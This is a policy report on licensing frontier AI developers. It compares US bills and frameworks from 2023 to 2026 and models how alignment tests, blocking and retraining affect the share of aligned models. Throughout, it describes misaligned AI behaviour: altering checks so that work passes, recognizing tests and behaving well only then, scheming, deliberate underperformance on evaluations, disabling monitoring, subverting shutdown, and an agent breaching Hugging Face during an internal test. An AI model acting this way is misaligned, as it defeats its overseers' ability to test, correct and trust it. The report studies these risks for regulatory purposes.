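# Process Requirements for Licensing Frontier AI Developers

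## What a license for frontier AI developers is

A license for frontier AI developers is permission that a company must get from a public authority before it trains or releases one of the most capable AI models. The authority can refuse the license, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. Frontier developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose models, which can write software, answer medical questions and operate a web browser. As of early December 2026, no US statute requires these companies to get a license, though several members of Congress and the head of OpenAI have called for a licensing requirement since 2023.

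The hard part of designing a license is setting its conditions. A regulator would like to require that the finished model be aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching or testing it. No current test can establish this. Partly for this reason, the proposals rely on process requirements, which are rules about what the developer must do rather than what the finished model must be like.

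### Registration, audits, liability and bans

Licensing differs from registration in the way a driver's license differs from a car's registration. An owner registers a car by filling in a form, and the state rarely has a reason to refuse. A driver must pass an exam to get a license, and the state can revoke it. Under a registration rule for AI, the government would know who is training what, which is useful, but officials would have no power to hold a model back.

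In a mandatory audit, an outside examiner checks the company's practices and writes a report. A bad report leads to a fine or a refusal of permission only if another rule provides for it. Liability applies after harm has occurred, when a victim sues and a court awards damages. Until then, the company decides how much to spend on precautions. A ban applies however careful the company is, because it has no conditions the company could meet.

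Real proposals mix these forms of regulation. The framework that Senator Blumenthal's office published in 2023 combines a licensing regime, which includes registration and audits, with liability to injured people. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across many fields and pause other advanced development until a new regulator has rules in place.

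Emergency powers resemble licensing, but they let a company go ahead unless the government makes the case for stopping it. Under a license, the company has to wait until it has made the case for going ahead. When there is little evidence about a model, that difference probably decides whether the company can proceed. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill is narrower and would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to halt the model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

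A U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938, falls between the two. It would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced system while out of compliance with the bill's duties, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. That clause makes compliance a condition of release, but it does not require an official's approval.

### Who would need one

Most US texts set the threshold at 10^26 training operations, where an operation is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, does roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. At that speed, one chip would need more than 3,000 years to reach the threshold and ten thousand would need a little under four months, though real training runs are slower. The threshold therefore covers companies that can use a large data center for months, but not university groups or most startups.

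The threshold of 10^26 operations entered US policy through President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report training runs above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The threshold seems to reflect the size of models at the time more than any measurement of danger, since it was somewhat above outside estimates of the compute used to train the largest ones. Utah's failed HB 286 and the FRONTIER Act both use the same threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). California's and New York's frontier laws also use it.

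A great advantage of compute as a criterion is that a company knows the figure before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a Senate hearing in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a compute threshold would be the easiest to write but would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a capability threshold, which he said would be harder to apply but more accurate, such as one for models that can manipulate what people believe or do, or models that can help create novel biological agents. If next year's methods can produce an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, a fixed compute threshold would let that model through.

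Some drafters use monetary thresholds, either alone or with other criteria. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million the year before, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A revenue test exempts small firms, but it also exempts a large firm's model until the model brings in enough revenue to qualify.

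The drafter also has to say whether the license is required for training, public release, internal use or some combination. A license required only for release would not cover unreleased models, which can also cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began in an internal evaluation with a model that OpenAI had not released.

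### Rules about the product and rules about the process

A rule that a ladder must bear a stated load is a product rule. An inspector can check it by loading the ladder, without looking at how the factory made it. Restaurant kitchens work under process rules, which require cooks to keep chilled food below a set temperature, log the readings and wash their hands. Inspectors cannot test every plate, so they check that cooks follow the practices that make unsafe food unlikely.

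Product rules are usually better when regulators can measure the outcome they care about, because these rules target it directly and leave the maker free to find a cheaper way to achieve it. Regulators fall back on process rules when they can't measure the outcome. The known weakness of process rules is that a company can follow them and still cause harm, as when a kitchen keeps a perfect temperature log but serves chicken that makes someone ill.

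The early licensing proposals include both product rules and process rules. Altman told the senators that he wanted "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed", such as a test of whether the model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. This is a product rule, and it is workable for some dangers, because a model that copies itself in a test has shown that it can. The Blumenthal framework, which Senator Josh Hawley co-wrote, makes a license depend on the developer "maintaining" programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and the reporting of adverse incidents. These are process rules, and a developer could maintain all of these programs and still produce a model with the wrong aims.

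### Why no regulator can certify an aligned model

Alignment concerns what a model tries to do. When asked to repair a program that fails its checks, an aligned model repairs the program, but an equally capable misaligned model might alter the checks so that the program passes. People who propose licenses worry about misaligned models that are very capable.

Testing, the first approach a regulator would think of, can miss serious misbehavior. If 10,000 test conversations turn up none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day could then have 30,000 bad ones daily. That estimate holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones, and they may not. Users think of things that testers did not, and a model that works for days with access to a company's computers encounters situations that no short test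 contains.

More tests would reduce that problem, but they would help much less with a model that behaves well because it is being tested. Unlike a steel beam, which carries the same load whether or not an inspector is present, an AI model can sometimes recognize a test. If a misaligned model behaves well whenever it recognizes one, its results look the same as an aligned model's.

Suppose a regulator is 80% confident before the tests that a model is aligned, and that aligned models always pass. If the tests catch half of all misaligned models, a pass raises the regulator's confidence to about 89%. If misaligned models always pass too, it stays at 80%, however many tests the developer runs.

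The other route would be to examine the model's internals. A model consists of a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, and its goals aren't written anywhere among them. Researchers can find patterns in those numbers that correspond to particular concepts, and can sometimes change the model's behavior by changing the patterns. But there is no agreed way to use such findings to determine what the model is aiming at, let alone one that a court would accept as grounds for refusing a license. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman in 2023, told the senators that even the makers of these systems "don't entirely understand how they work". Researchers have learned more since then, but not enough to certify a model.

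Medical licensing is a fair argument for process rules. States license doctors without being able to read their minds, and medical boards rely on years of supervised training and practice as well as on exams. But people have thousands of years of experience with how other people turn out and only a few years with these models, which weakens the comparison. If a reliable way to read a model's aims appears, it would be sensible to let the licensing authority replace process conditions with a direct test.

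### From the 2023 hearing to December 2026

The idea of licensing frontier developers reached Congress on May 16, 2023, at a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Altman proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the license away. Senator Lindsey Graham compared the proposed agency to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, since nobody may build a nuclear plant without permission. He thought the threat of being put out of business would be a good incentive. Marcus suggested the Food and Drug Administration as a model, with the company arguing before outside scientists that the benefits outweigh the harms.

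Christina Montgomery of IBM instead wanted rules for particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency. Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not picture a licensing scheme broad enough for the technology, and Altman answered that he meant future systems much more powerful than those of 2023. The law firm Pillsbury counted Graham, Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who supported a federal AI agency, while AIwire (2023) reported that some experts applauded Altman's proposal and others disdained it. Another worry was that licenses protect the companies that already hold them. In 2026 Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was still warning against safety rules that work as an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

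The Blumenthal and Hawley framework followed in September 2023. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, pointed out in its response that before a government can license AI firms, someone has to define the harms those firms must mitigate. Defining them is still difficult, and it is most difficult for alignment.

Three years later, Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary framework for national-security assessments of frontier models and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before deployment, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both off for all customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude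 Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Mills reports that the department required export licenses for the two models. These licenses govern who may receive a model but don't restrict how the company trains it.

The White House finalized the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, treats the framework as de facto licensing, and noted in October that outsiders still could not tell which models it covers. If he is right, outsiders cannot check whether developers meet the conditions they face. On September 29, six technology companies also signed a one-page White House accord whose promises include internal controls to "track model alignment".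 Baker Botts notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

Congress has not settled the matter. Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In November, Democrats won majorities in both houses, starting in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the party as eager to use its new majorities and the FRONTIER Act as already under revision. Two pending proposals come close to full licensing. The Sanders and Casar bill would require companies to get government authorization to develop or distribute advanced models (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*). Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed federal charters for AI companies, modeled on those of national banks, but her proposal is a framework that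 has not yet been introduced as a bill (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*).

Some states impose similar duties without requiring a license. *United States*, a lawyer's overview by Tam from November 2026, lists four. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, Illinois will require a yearly independent audit from 2028, and Connecticut has rules on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. Developers must comply with these laws, but they do not need a state's permission to release a model.

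A license could require five main things of a developer, either as new duties or as conditions for releasing a model: documentation of what the developer did and why it thinks the model is safe; security for the model and the computers it runs on; red-teaming, or adversarial testing to bring out harmful behavior; staged deployment, or release in steps; and incident reporting. An authority can use outside audits to find out whether the developer did these things. The question for each duty is whether it could make the model more likely to be aligned, only limits the damage a misaligned model can do, or only leaves a record that the developer was diligent.

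## What the proposals would require

A license condition has force only if a developer can fail it, so a drafter comparing the proposals needs to know which companies each one covers, what they would have to do, when officials would refuse a license, and what a company risks by proceeding without one. Members of Congress have written several frameworks and a few full bills since 2023. Most are fairly specific about duties, but several include almost nothing about refusing a license.

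### The Blumenthal and Hawley framework

The 2023 framework from Senator Blumenthal's office covers companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, with GPT-4 as its example, and companies whose models are used in high-risk situations such as facial recognition. It has no compute threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold in most later texts, so most of those texts would not cover it. The framework would also have put a small facial-recognition company under the same licensing body as OpenAI.

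An applicant would register information about its models and maintain the four programs the license depends on, including risk management and incident reporting. The licensing body could audit applicants and would run a public database of models and significant failures. Developers would also have to tell users about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate the model.

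It's less clear what would lead to a refusal, because the framework has no standard for how good a program must be. Read literally, it lets the authority refuse a license to a company that does no testing, but not to one whose tests found something alarming. It also has no schedule of penalties, only enforcement by the oversight body and lawsuits by injured people. A full bill would presumably have filled these gaps, but the bill that the same two senators introduced in 2025 doesn't include a licensing requirement.

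The framework neither mentions nor excludes alignment or loss of control, so a licensing body could have counted alignment tests as part of the required testing, an option the next group of senators removed.

### The Romney framework and its license tiers

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a license for a much smaller set of models. AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), an entry in a Georgetown archive of AI policies, reproduces their text. The proposal would cover future models that take more than 10^26 operations to train and are either general-purpose or meant for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work.

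Under the framework, companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware would have to vet their customers and report big purchases. A developer would have to notify an oversight body before starting a training run, build in safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks, and follow cybersecurity standards to protect the model from leaks and theft. It would need a license only to release the model. Officials would therefore know about every large training run, but the framework gives them no power to stop one.

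The license would come in tiers that determine how widely a developer may share the model. A low-risk model could get a license for open-source release, which lets anyone download it, while a riskier one could get a license only for vetted customers or limited public use. This is the only one of the congressional texts that writes staged deployment into the license itself. But it has no rule for moving a model from one tier to the next as experience accumulates, so officials would have to make the important judgment at the start. They could not correct a mistaken open-source license later, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

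Officials would choose the tier through an evaluation that "would only consider" whether the model has sufficient safeguards against the four risks. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, a release from Sen. Reed's office, Romney described the aim as stopping foreign adversaries and bad actors from misusing advanced AI. On these terms, a model that gave no help to weapon builders but had goals of its own could qualify for the open-source tier.

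The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has long worked on the control of advanced AI, objected that the framework left out loss of control. Loss of control means an AI system acting against the wishes of the people who run it, in a way they cannot easily stop. MIRI was right about the text, which would only have asked the oversight body to study "unforeseen challenges and new risks" and report on them to Congress.

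There is a decent case for the senators' choice to leave misalignment out of licensing decisions. Testers can ask a model for help with a nerve agent and compare the answer with what a person could find in a library, but no comparable test exists for a model's aims. An authority that could refuse a license over suspected misalignment might do so on a hunch, or be accused of it every time. However, the framework also excludes cases where there is evidence of misalignment. If a model switched off its own monitoring during a weapons test, the evaluators would have to ignore that when deciding how many people could use it.

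### S. 5616: a 90-day review for weapons and cyber risks

Romney turned the framework into a bill in December 2024, shortly before he left the Senate, and it expired when that Congress ended a few weeks later. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), or S. 5616, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, under a new Under Secretary. The bill added radiological risks to the four in the framework, but it did not add loss of control, and it dropped the license tiers.

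A company wanting to release a covered model would first run an evaluation designed by the office. The evaluation compares how well a person could create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat with the model and without it. The company submits the results with a written notice. The Under Secretary may then open a review, and must finish it within 90 days of accepting the notice. Reviewers score the results against a standard rubric and decide whether the company has done enough to reduce the five risks. If it hasn't, the Under Secretary may prohibit release, with an explanation. The company can then submit new material and ask for another review, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

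The bill uses "may" for both the review and the ban, which leaves both optional for officials. If they do nothing, the company can release the model, so the bill creates a veto rather than a license. It also doesn't require the company to wait for the review. The criminal penalty, up to 10 years in prison, applies to knowingly releasing a model that the Under Secretary has already prohibited. On a strict reading, a company could therefore release a model the day after filing its notice. The office's regulations might have closed that gap, but it would be better to put the waiting period in the statute.

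The bill's only stated ground for prohibiting a model's release is insufficient mitigation of the five risks. Developers would also have to follow the Commerce Department's red-teaming standards and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's security standards for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Reviewers would check compliance with these standards. A company that neglected its security would face daily fines but could still release its model, unless officials tied the neglect to one of the five risks.

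The bill excludes alignment in two places. The red-teaming standards may address "only" methods for reducing the five risks, and the Under Secretary "may not require" evaluations that test for anything else. This could weaken even the misuse tests. A model that deliberately did badly on a biology evaluation would look harmless, and a test for deliberate underperformance isn't obviously a test for biological risk. The office might have argued that it was, since the biology result means little without it. It could also have argued that a model that breaks out of its test environment is a cyber risk. Both arguments are plausible, but a company's lawyers would contest them, and the drafters could have avoided the dispute by adding one more risk to the list.

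The review would also not apply to a model that a company kept for its own engineers, because a model is covered only if it is accessible to users in the United States, and deployment means giving access to somebody outside the developer. Outside the review process, the bill would have required owners of the largest data centers to report where those centers are. The cutoff was 10^20 operations a second. A data center of that size, running at full theoretical speed, would reach the 10^26 threshold in about 12 days.

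### S. 2938: tests for scheming, with no passing grade

By contrast, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill of September 2025, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, puts misalignment at the center of the testing. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a program to estimate how likely each advanced system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", a category that includes loss of control and scheming. Scheming means that a system deceives the people who design or run it, for example by hiding its real abilities and objectives or by trying to get around oversight or shutdown.

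These are close to the behaviors a definition of misalignment would list. But the definition of loss of control is so broad that it also covers ordinary faults. A system meets it by behaving "contrary to its instruction", as a chatbot does when it answers in French after a request for English. Testers would have to judge severity themselves, because the bill provides no standard for it.

Every developer of a system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and weights. The department would run classified tests, including red-teaming by people as skilled as sophisticated attackers and, where feasible, blind evaluations and assessments by third parties. It would give the developer a formal report on the risks found and draw up recommended containment and mitigation measures.

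Under the bill, a company that has taken part in the program and supplied the materials may deploy its model regardless of what the report contains. A model that schemed in every test could go on sale the next day without a fine. The fine of at least $1 million a day applies only to a company that stays out of the program, withholds materials or deploys while doing either. The measures that the department recommends are not binding.

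The purpose clause suggests that the senators intended this. They wanted data for Congress. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that recommends, among other things, "licensing requirements". The program would end after seven years. S. 2938 is therefore best read as a compulsory study that might lead to a license. Its tests could still improve a model if the developer chose to fix the problems they revealed.

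Turning S. 2938 into a license would require a clause stating which findings block release. That clause would be hard to write because using the bill's own definition of loss of control would block nearly every model. A much narrower definition might block none, since a model able to scheme might also recognize the test and pass it.

### The Senate in 2026

The most serious Senate negotiations of 2026 were among Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks. They discussed a duty of care, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which relied on a Senate aide and a lobbyist. Developers would have to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, the commerce secretary could ask them to prove they had, and government auditors could test their products. Reuters could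 not find out what would count as "reasonable".

The negotiators were also debating a role for federal courts when the government wants to block a model. A duty of care could cover alignment, since a company that released a model it knew to be deceptive would have trouble arguing that it had acted reasonably. But the company would have to provide proof only if the commerce secretary asked for it, whereas a license would require proof in every case.

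President Trump suggested he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI. When the talks stalled in September, Cruz told Everett and Gold that there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. In November he was more hopeful, saying he wanted the two parties to find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. In the same report, Democratic senator John Hickenlooper listed strong requirements for third-party evaluation among his priorities.

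Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee in 2027, has a framework of six principles. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, they include enforceable safety standards written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Reportable incidents include loss of control over autonomous agents and unsafe recursive self-improvement (AI systems designing more capable AI systems), according to Crowell & Moring. Neither summary mentions what happens when a model fails its audit. Without a consequence, the audit would work much like the testing in S. 2938.

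Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 framework includes a SAFE AI Act that would have NIST lead a process for testing and verifying models. It would also ban software made to bypass AI safety controls. The ban would apply to people who misuse models and wouldn't affect how developers train them.

The bill from Sanders and Casar goes furthest. Its pause on advanced development would apply above 10^25 operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The pause could not end until a new cabinet-level agency had set up a review process for models. The agency would also monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. People who evade the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

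The agency would therefore set most of the license conditions, while the bill would mainly specify what no license could permit. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence, which it would prohibit, include the ability to accelerate AI research and development. Companies already use their models for that, so a court reading this criterion in isolation might find that models now on sale are illegal. A related House plan from Representative Ro Khanna would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal guardrails exist and impose criminal penalties on employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable safeguards.

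### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the most detailed House bill, would not require developers to hold a license. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill grew out of a June discussion draft, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes as covering transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent verification organizations (private bodies that assess developers' safeguards).

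The July bill places more duties on larger developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. Any developer above 10^26 operations must report critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must cover the model's capabilities, intended uses and risk assessments. A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years, must also publish a safety framework, follow it and be audited yearly. The framework must cover risk thresholds, the security of model weights, incident response, and decisions about deployment and internal use. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, must also hire a verification organization for continuing assessment.

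The bill covers part of alignment. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight. The harm must reach 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Some cases of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls also count as incidents. So a developer's framework has to address loss of control as a source of catastrophe, but the developer doesn't have to show that the model is aligned.

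The verification organization assesses whether safeguards provide "acceptable" mitigation, which the bill defines as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that a company expects to produce $100 billion in benefits would pass even with a 5% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected damage is $50 billion. For misalignment, nobody knows how to estimate the probability of such damage, so the result would depend heavily on whose guess the assessor accepted.

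No model would need approval before release. The commerce secretary's power to act against an imminent catastrophic risk would also cover a model's development and its use inside the company. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order at a hearing. According to the summary, no federal official could use any other power to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. If Congress later wanted a licensing authority to be able to refuse models on the same grounds, it would first have to amend that clause.

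Trahan has been rewriting the bill since the election. Her November summary describes a version that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, whereas the July text would have barred new state duties in the same areas. She had not released the full text when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) appeared on November 29. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that the rewrite would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not signed on. For alignment, the duties on recursive self-improvement are probably the most useful change, because a misaligned model that helps to train its successor could pass on its faults.

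Two related texts also rely on stopping a model after the fact. Anthropic's draft bill would do this through a court order. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would make covered companies keep the ability to shut their systems down and would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. It would probably not have applied to that breach, which began in an internal test.

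### Designs from think tanks and academics

Think tanks, which don't have to pass legislation, have proposed stricter licenses. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a model law, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It sorts AI systems by level of concern and would require a permit both to train and to release those at the high end. Narrow tools such as self-driving cars would get a fast-track exemption. Because developers would need a permit before training, officials could refuse a training run, whereas under the Romney framework they would only learn of it.

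*A Narrow Path* (2024), by the London campaign group ControlAI, proposes separate licenses for operating large computing clusters, training a model above a threshold, and putting a trained model to a significant new use. The third is unusual. A model that is reasonably safe at answering questions may not be safe once it has access to a bank account, and a license tied only to release would not cover that change. The plan also bans some things outright, including AI systems that improve other AI systems and those that can break out of their environment. It addresses alignment more directly than any of the Senate texts, but it would require much more from the regulator.

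The best-known academic design is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, some of whom worked at AI companies. It calls on governments to create processes for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements that keep regulators informed, and a way to enforce the standards. For enforcement, it discusses requiring a license to deploy a model and perhaps also to develop one. Its initial standards include risk assessments before deployment, outside scrutiny, deployment decisions based on the assessed risk, and monitoring after deployment. The assessments would cover a model's dangerous capabilities and its controllability. The Romney text omitted controllability a year later.

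Other academics doubt that a license can work yet. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), examined approval regulation, which the Food and Drug Administration uses for new drugs. Under this system, a company must run required experiments and the government licenses the product partly on the results. They found that it fits frontier AI badly in several ways. A developer can keep changing a model after approval and customers can build on it, whereas a drug is a definite molecule. Regulators also have a fair idea of the kinds of harm a drug may do, but are uncertain what kinds AI may do. Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval regulation, and they expected better testing methods and experience with milder rules to help.

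In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues compared licensing with disclosure, registration and auditing. They worried mainly that lawmakers pick a tool before settling which harm it should prevent, and that the government might lack the technical staff to run it. Some of the texts above support their concern. The Blumenthal framework used one license for both frontier models and facial recognition, and S. 2938 would test for scheming even though there is no decision the results could inform.

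*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that evidence about AI risks is thin, but argues that lawmakers who wait for more may wait too long, because companies hold most of the information and have little reason to produce more. It recommends starting with process rules that generate evidence, such as registration, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. On this view, S. 2938 looks better as a way to gather evidence than as a safety measure. The argument supports duties to test and report, but it gives less support to a license that officials could refuse, since the evidence for refusing would only come later.

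### The congressional texts side by side

The table compares the main congressional texts on five duties. A dash marks a duty missing from the text or from its published summaries.

| Proposal | Documentation | Security | Red-teaming or testing | Staged deployment | Incident reporting | Alignment in scope? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Registration and public disclosure | — | Testing before deployment | — | Yes | Not mentioned |
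| Romney framework, 2024 | Notice before training; possible reports on safeguards | Yes | Evaluation for four misuse risks | Yes, through license tiers | — | No |
| S. 5616, 2024 | Reports on testing and security | Yes | Yes, for five risks only | — | — | No, requiring such tests is barred |
| S. 2938, 2025 | Code, data and weights on request | — | Yes, by the government | — | — | Yes, but results don't affect release |
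| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Published framework and model reports | Yes, for model weights | Risk assessments | Left to the developer's framework | Yes | Partly: loss of control and some deception |
| Cantwell framework, 2026 | — | — | Audits before release | — | Yes | Partly: loss of control of agents |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | Left to new agency | Left to new agency | Model review | — | — | Yes, including subverting shutdown |

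The Romney framework and S. 5616 give officials the clearest power to refuse a release, but neither covers alignment. In the other proposals, which do cover it, officials either have no power to refuse, would have to find an emergency first, or would be working under rules that have not been written.

### Similar duties without a license

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois already have many of these duties in law. Among the state laws, California's SB 53 comes close to addressing alignment because its definition of catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act closely follows, includes a model that evades its developer's control. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold for training compute than the state laws, at 10^25 operations. Developers of models above that threshold must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, reduce serious risks, secure the models and report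 serious incidents. A voluntary EU code of practice, which companies can follow to show compliance, lists loss of control among the risks to assess. The European Commission can require a company to restrict a model or take it off the market, but neither the EU nor these states require developers to get permission before releasing one.

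## How a process duty could make an aligned model more likely

A duty can sound relevant to alignment without making an aligned model any more likely, as with the tests for scheming in S. 2938, which could not block a release. A drafter can check for this by imagining a developer about to train a model and asking how the outcome would differ if the duty applied.

### The four effects

- A duty has a *model effect* if it changes how the developer trains or repairs the model, so that an aligned model becomes more likely. Example: a developer whose model tampers with its own tests must find out what in training rewarded the tampering and remove it.
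- A duty has a *filter effect* if it keeps misaligned models from being released more often than aligned ones. Example: a developer may not release a model that lied to its testers.
- A duty has a *harm-limiting effect* if it reduces what a misaligned model can do without making alignment more likely. Example: a person must approve every payment the model makes.
- A duty is *record only* if it produces evidence of effort and has none of these effects. Example: a developer must file a yearly count of its testing hours, which no official has to read.

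One duty can have several effects, and much depends on what it requires after a bad result. A red-teaming duty has a filter effect if a bad result blocks release, and it can have a model effect if the developer must fix the cause. If the developer only has to file the results, the duty is record only.

Limiting harm can reduce expected damage as much as the other effects. If 30% of released models are misaligned, a rule that halves the damage each of them can do lowers expected damage as much as raising the aligned share from 70% to 85%. But the rule doesn't change the models' aims, so the limit has to keep working as models become more capable.

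### Blocking the models that fail

Blocking models that fail an alignment test can raise the share of released models that are aligned. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose for illustration that 70% of candidate models are aligned, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 40% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 630 of the 700 aligned models and 120 of the 300 misaligned ones pass. If officials block every model that fails, developers release 750 models, of which 630, or 84%, are aligned. The rule holds back the other 250, including 70 aligned models that failed by mistake.

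Now suppose misaligned models also pass 90% of the time. This could happen if they recognize the test, and OpenAI's alignment researchers report that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Developers would then release 630 aligned models and 270 misaligned ones, so 70% of released models would be aligned, the same share as with no test. The rule would still hold back 10% of candidates, but a passing result would be evidence only that the developer had been diligent in running the test.

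The odds that a released model is aligned equal the odds before the test times the ratio of aligned models' pass rate to misaligned models' pass rate. In the first case, the starting odds are 70 to 30, or about 2.33, and the ratio of pass rates is 90 to 40, or 2.25, so the final odds are 5.25 to 1, a probability of 84%. A duty with a model effect raises the starting odds, while one with a filter effect relies on the ratio of pass rates. If aligned and misaligned models pass equally often, blocking the models that fail does not improve the odds.

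A developer's overall pass rate doesn't reveal that ratio. *Calibrating alignment evals*, an online essay, points out that a 97% pass rate means something very different when the test's sensitivity, the share of misaligned models it catches, is 60% than when it is 99%. A license condition that requires pass rates but not an estimate of sensitivity omits the number officials need most.

No regulator will ever see 1,000 frontier models, of course. For a single model, the 70% is better read as a degree of confidence.

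### Retraining the models that fail

A developer that has spent a lot on a model will usually want to fix it instead of throwing it away. Suppose the rule allows this, and developers retrain every failed model until it passes. They now release all 1,000 candidates. The 120 misaligned models that passed the first time are still misaligned, since nobody knew they needed fixing. How many of the released models are misaligned therefore depends on what retraining does to the 180 misaligned models that the test caught.

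| What happens to models that fail | Aligned share of released models | Candidates held back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officials block them | 84% | 25% |
| Officials block them, but misaligned models pass as often as aligned ones | 70% | 10% |
| Developers retrain them and repair every misaligned one | 88% | None |
| Developers retrain them and repair half of the misaligned ones | 79% | None |
| Developers retrain them, and the misaligned ones all learn to hide the fault | 70% | None |

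To use other numbers, let p be the share of candidates that are aligned, a the pass rate of aligned models, m the pass rate of misaligned ones, and r the share of caught misaligned models that retraining really repairs. Then:

- Aligned share with blocking = pa / (pa + (1 − p)m)
- Aligned share with retraining = p + (1 − p)(1 − m)r

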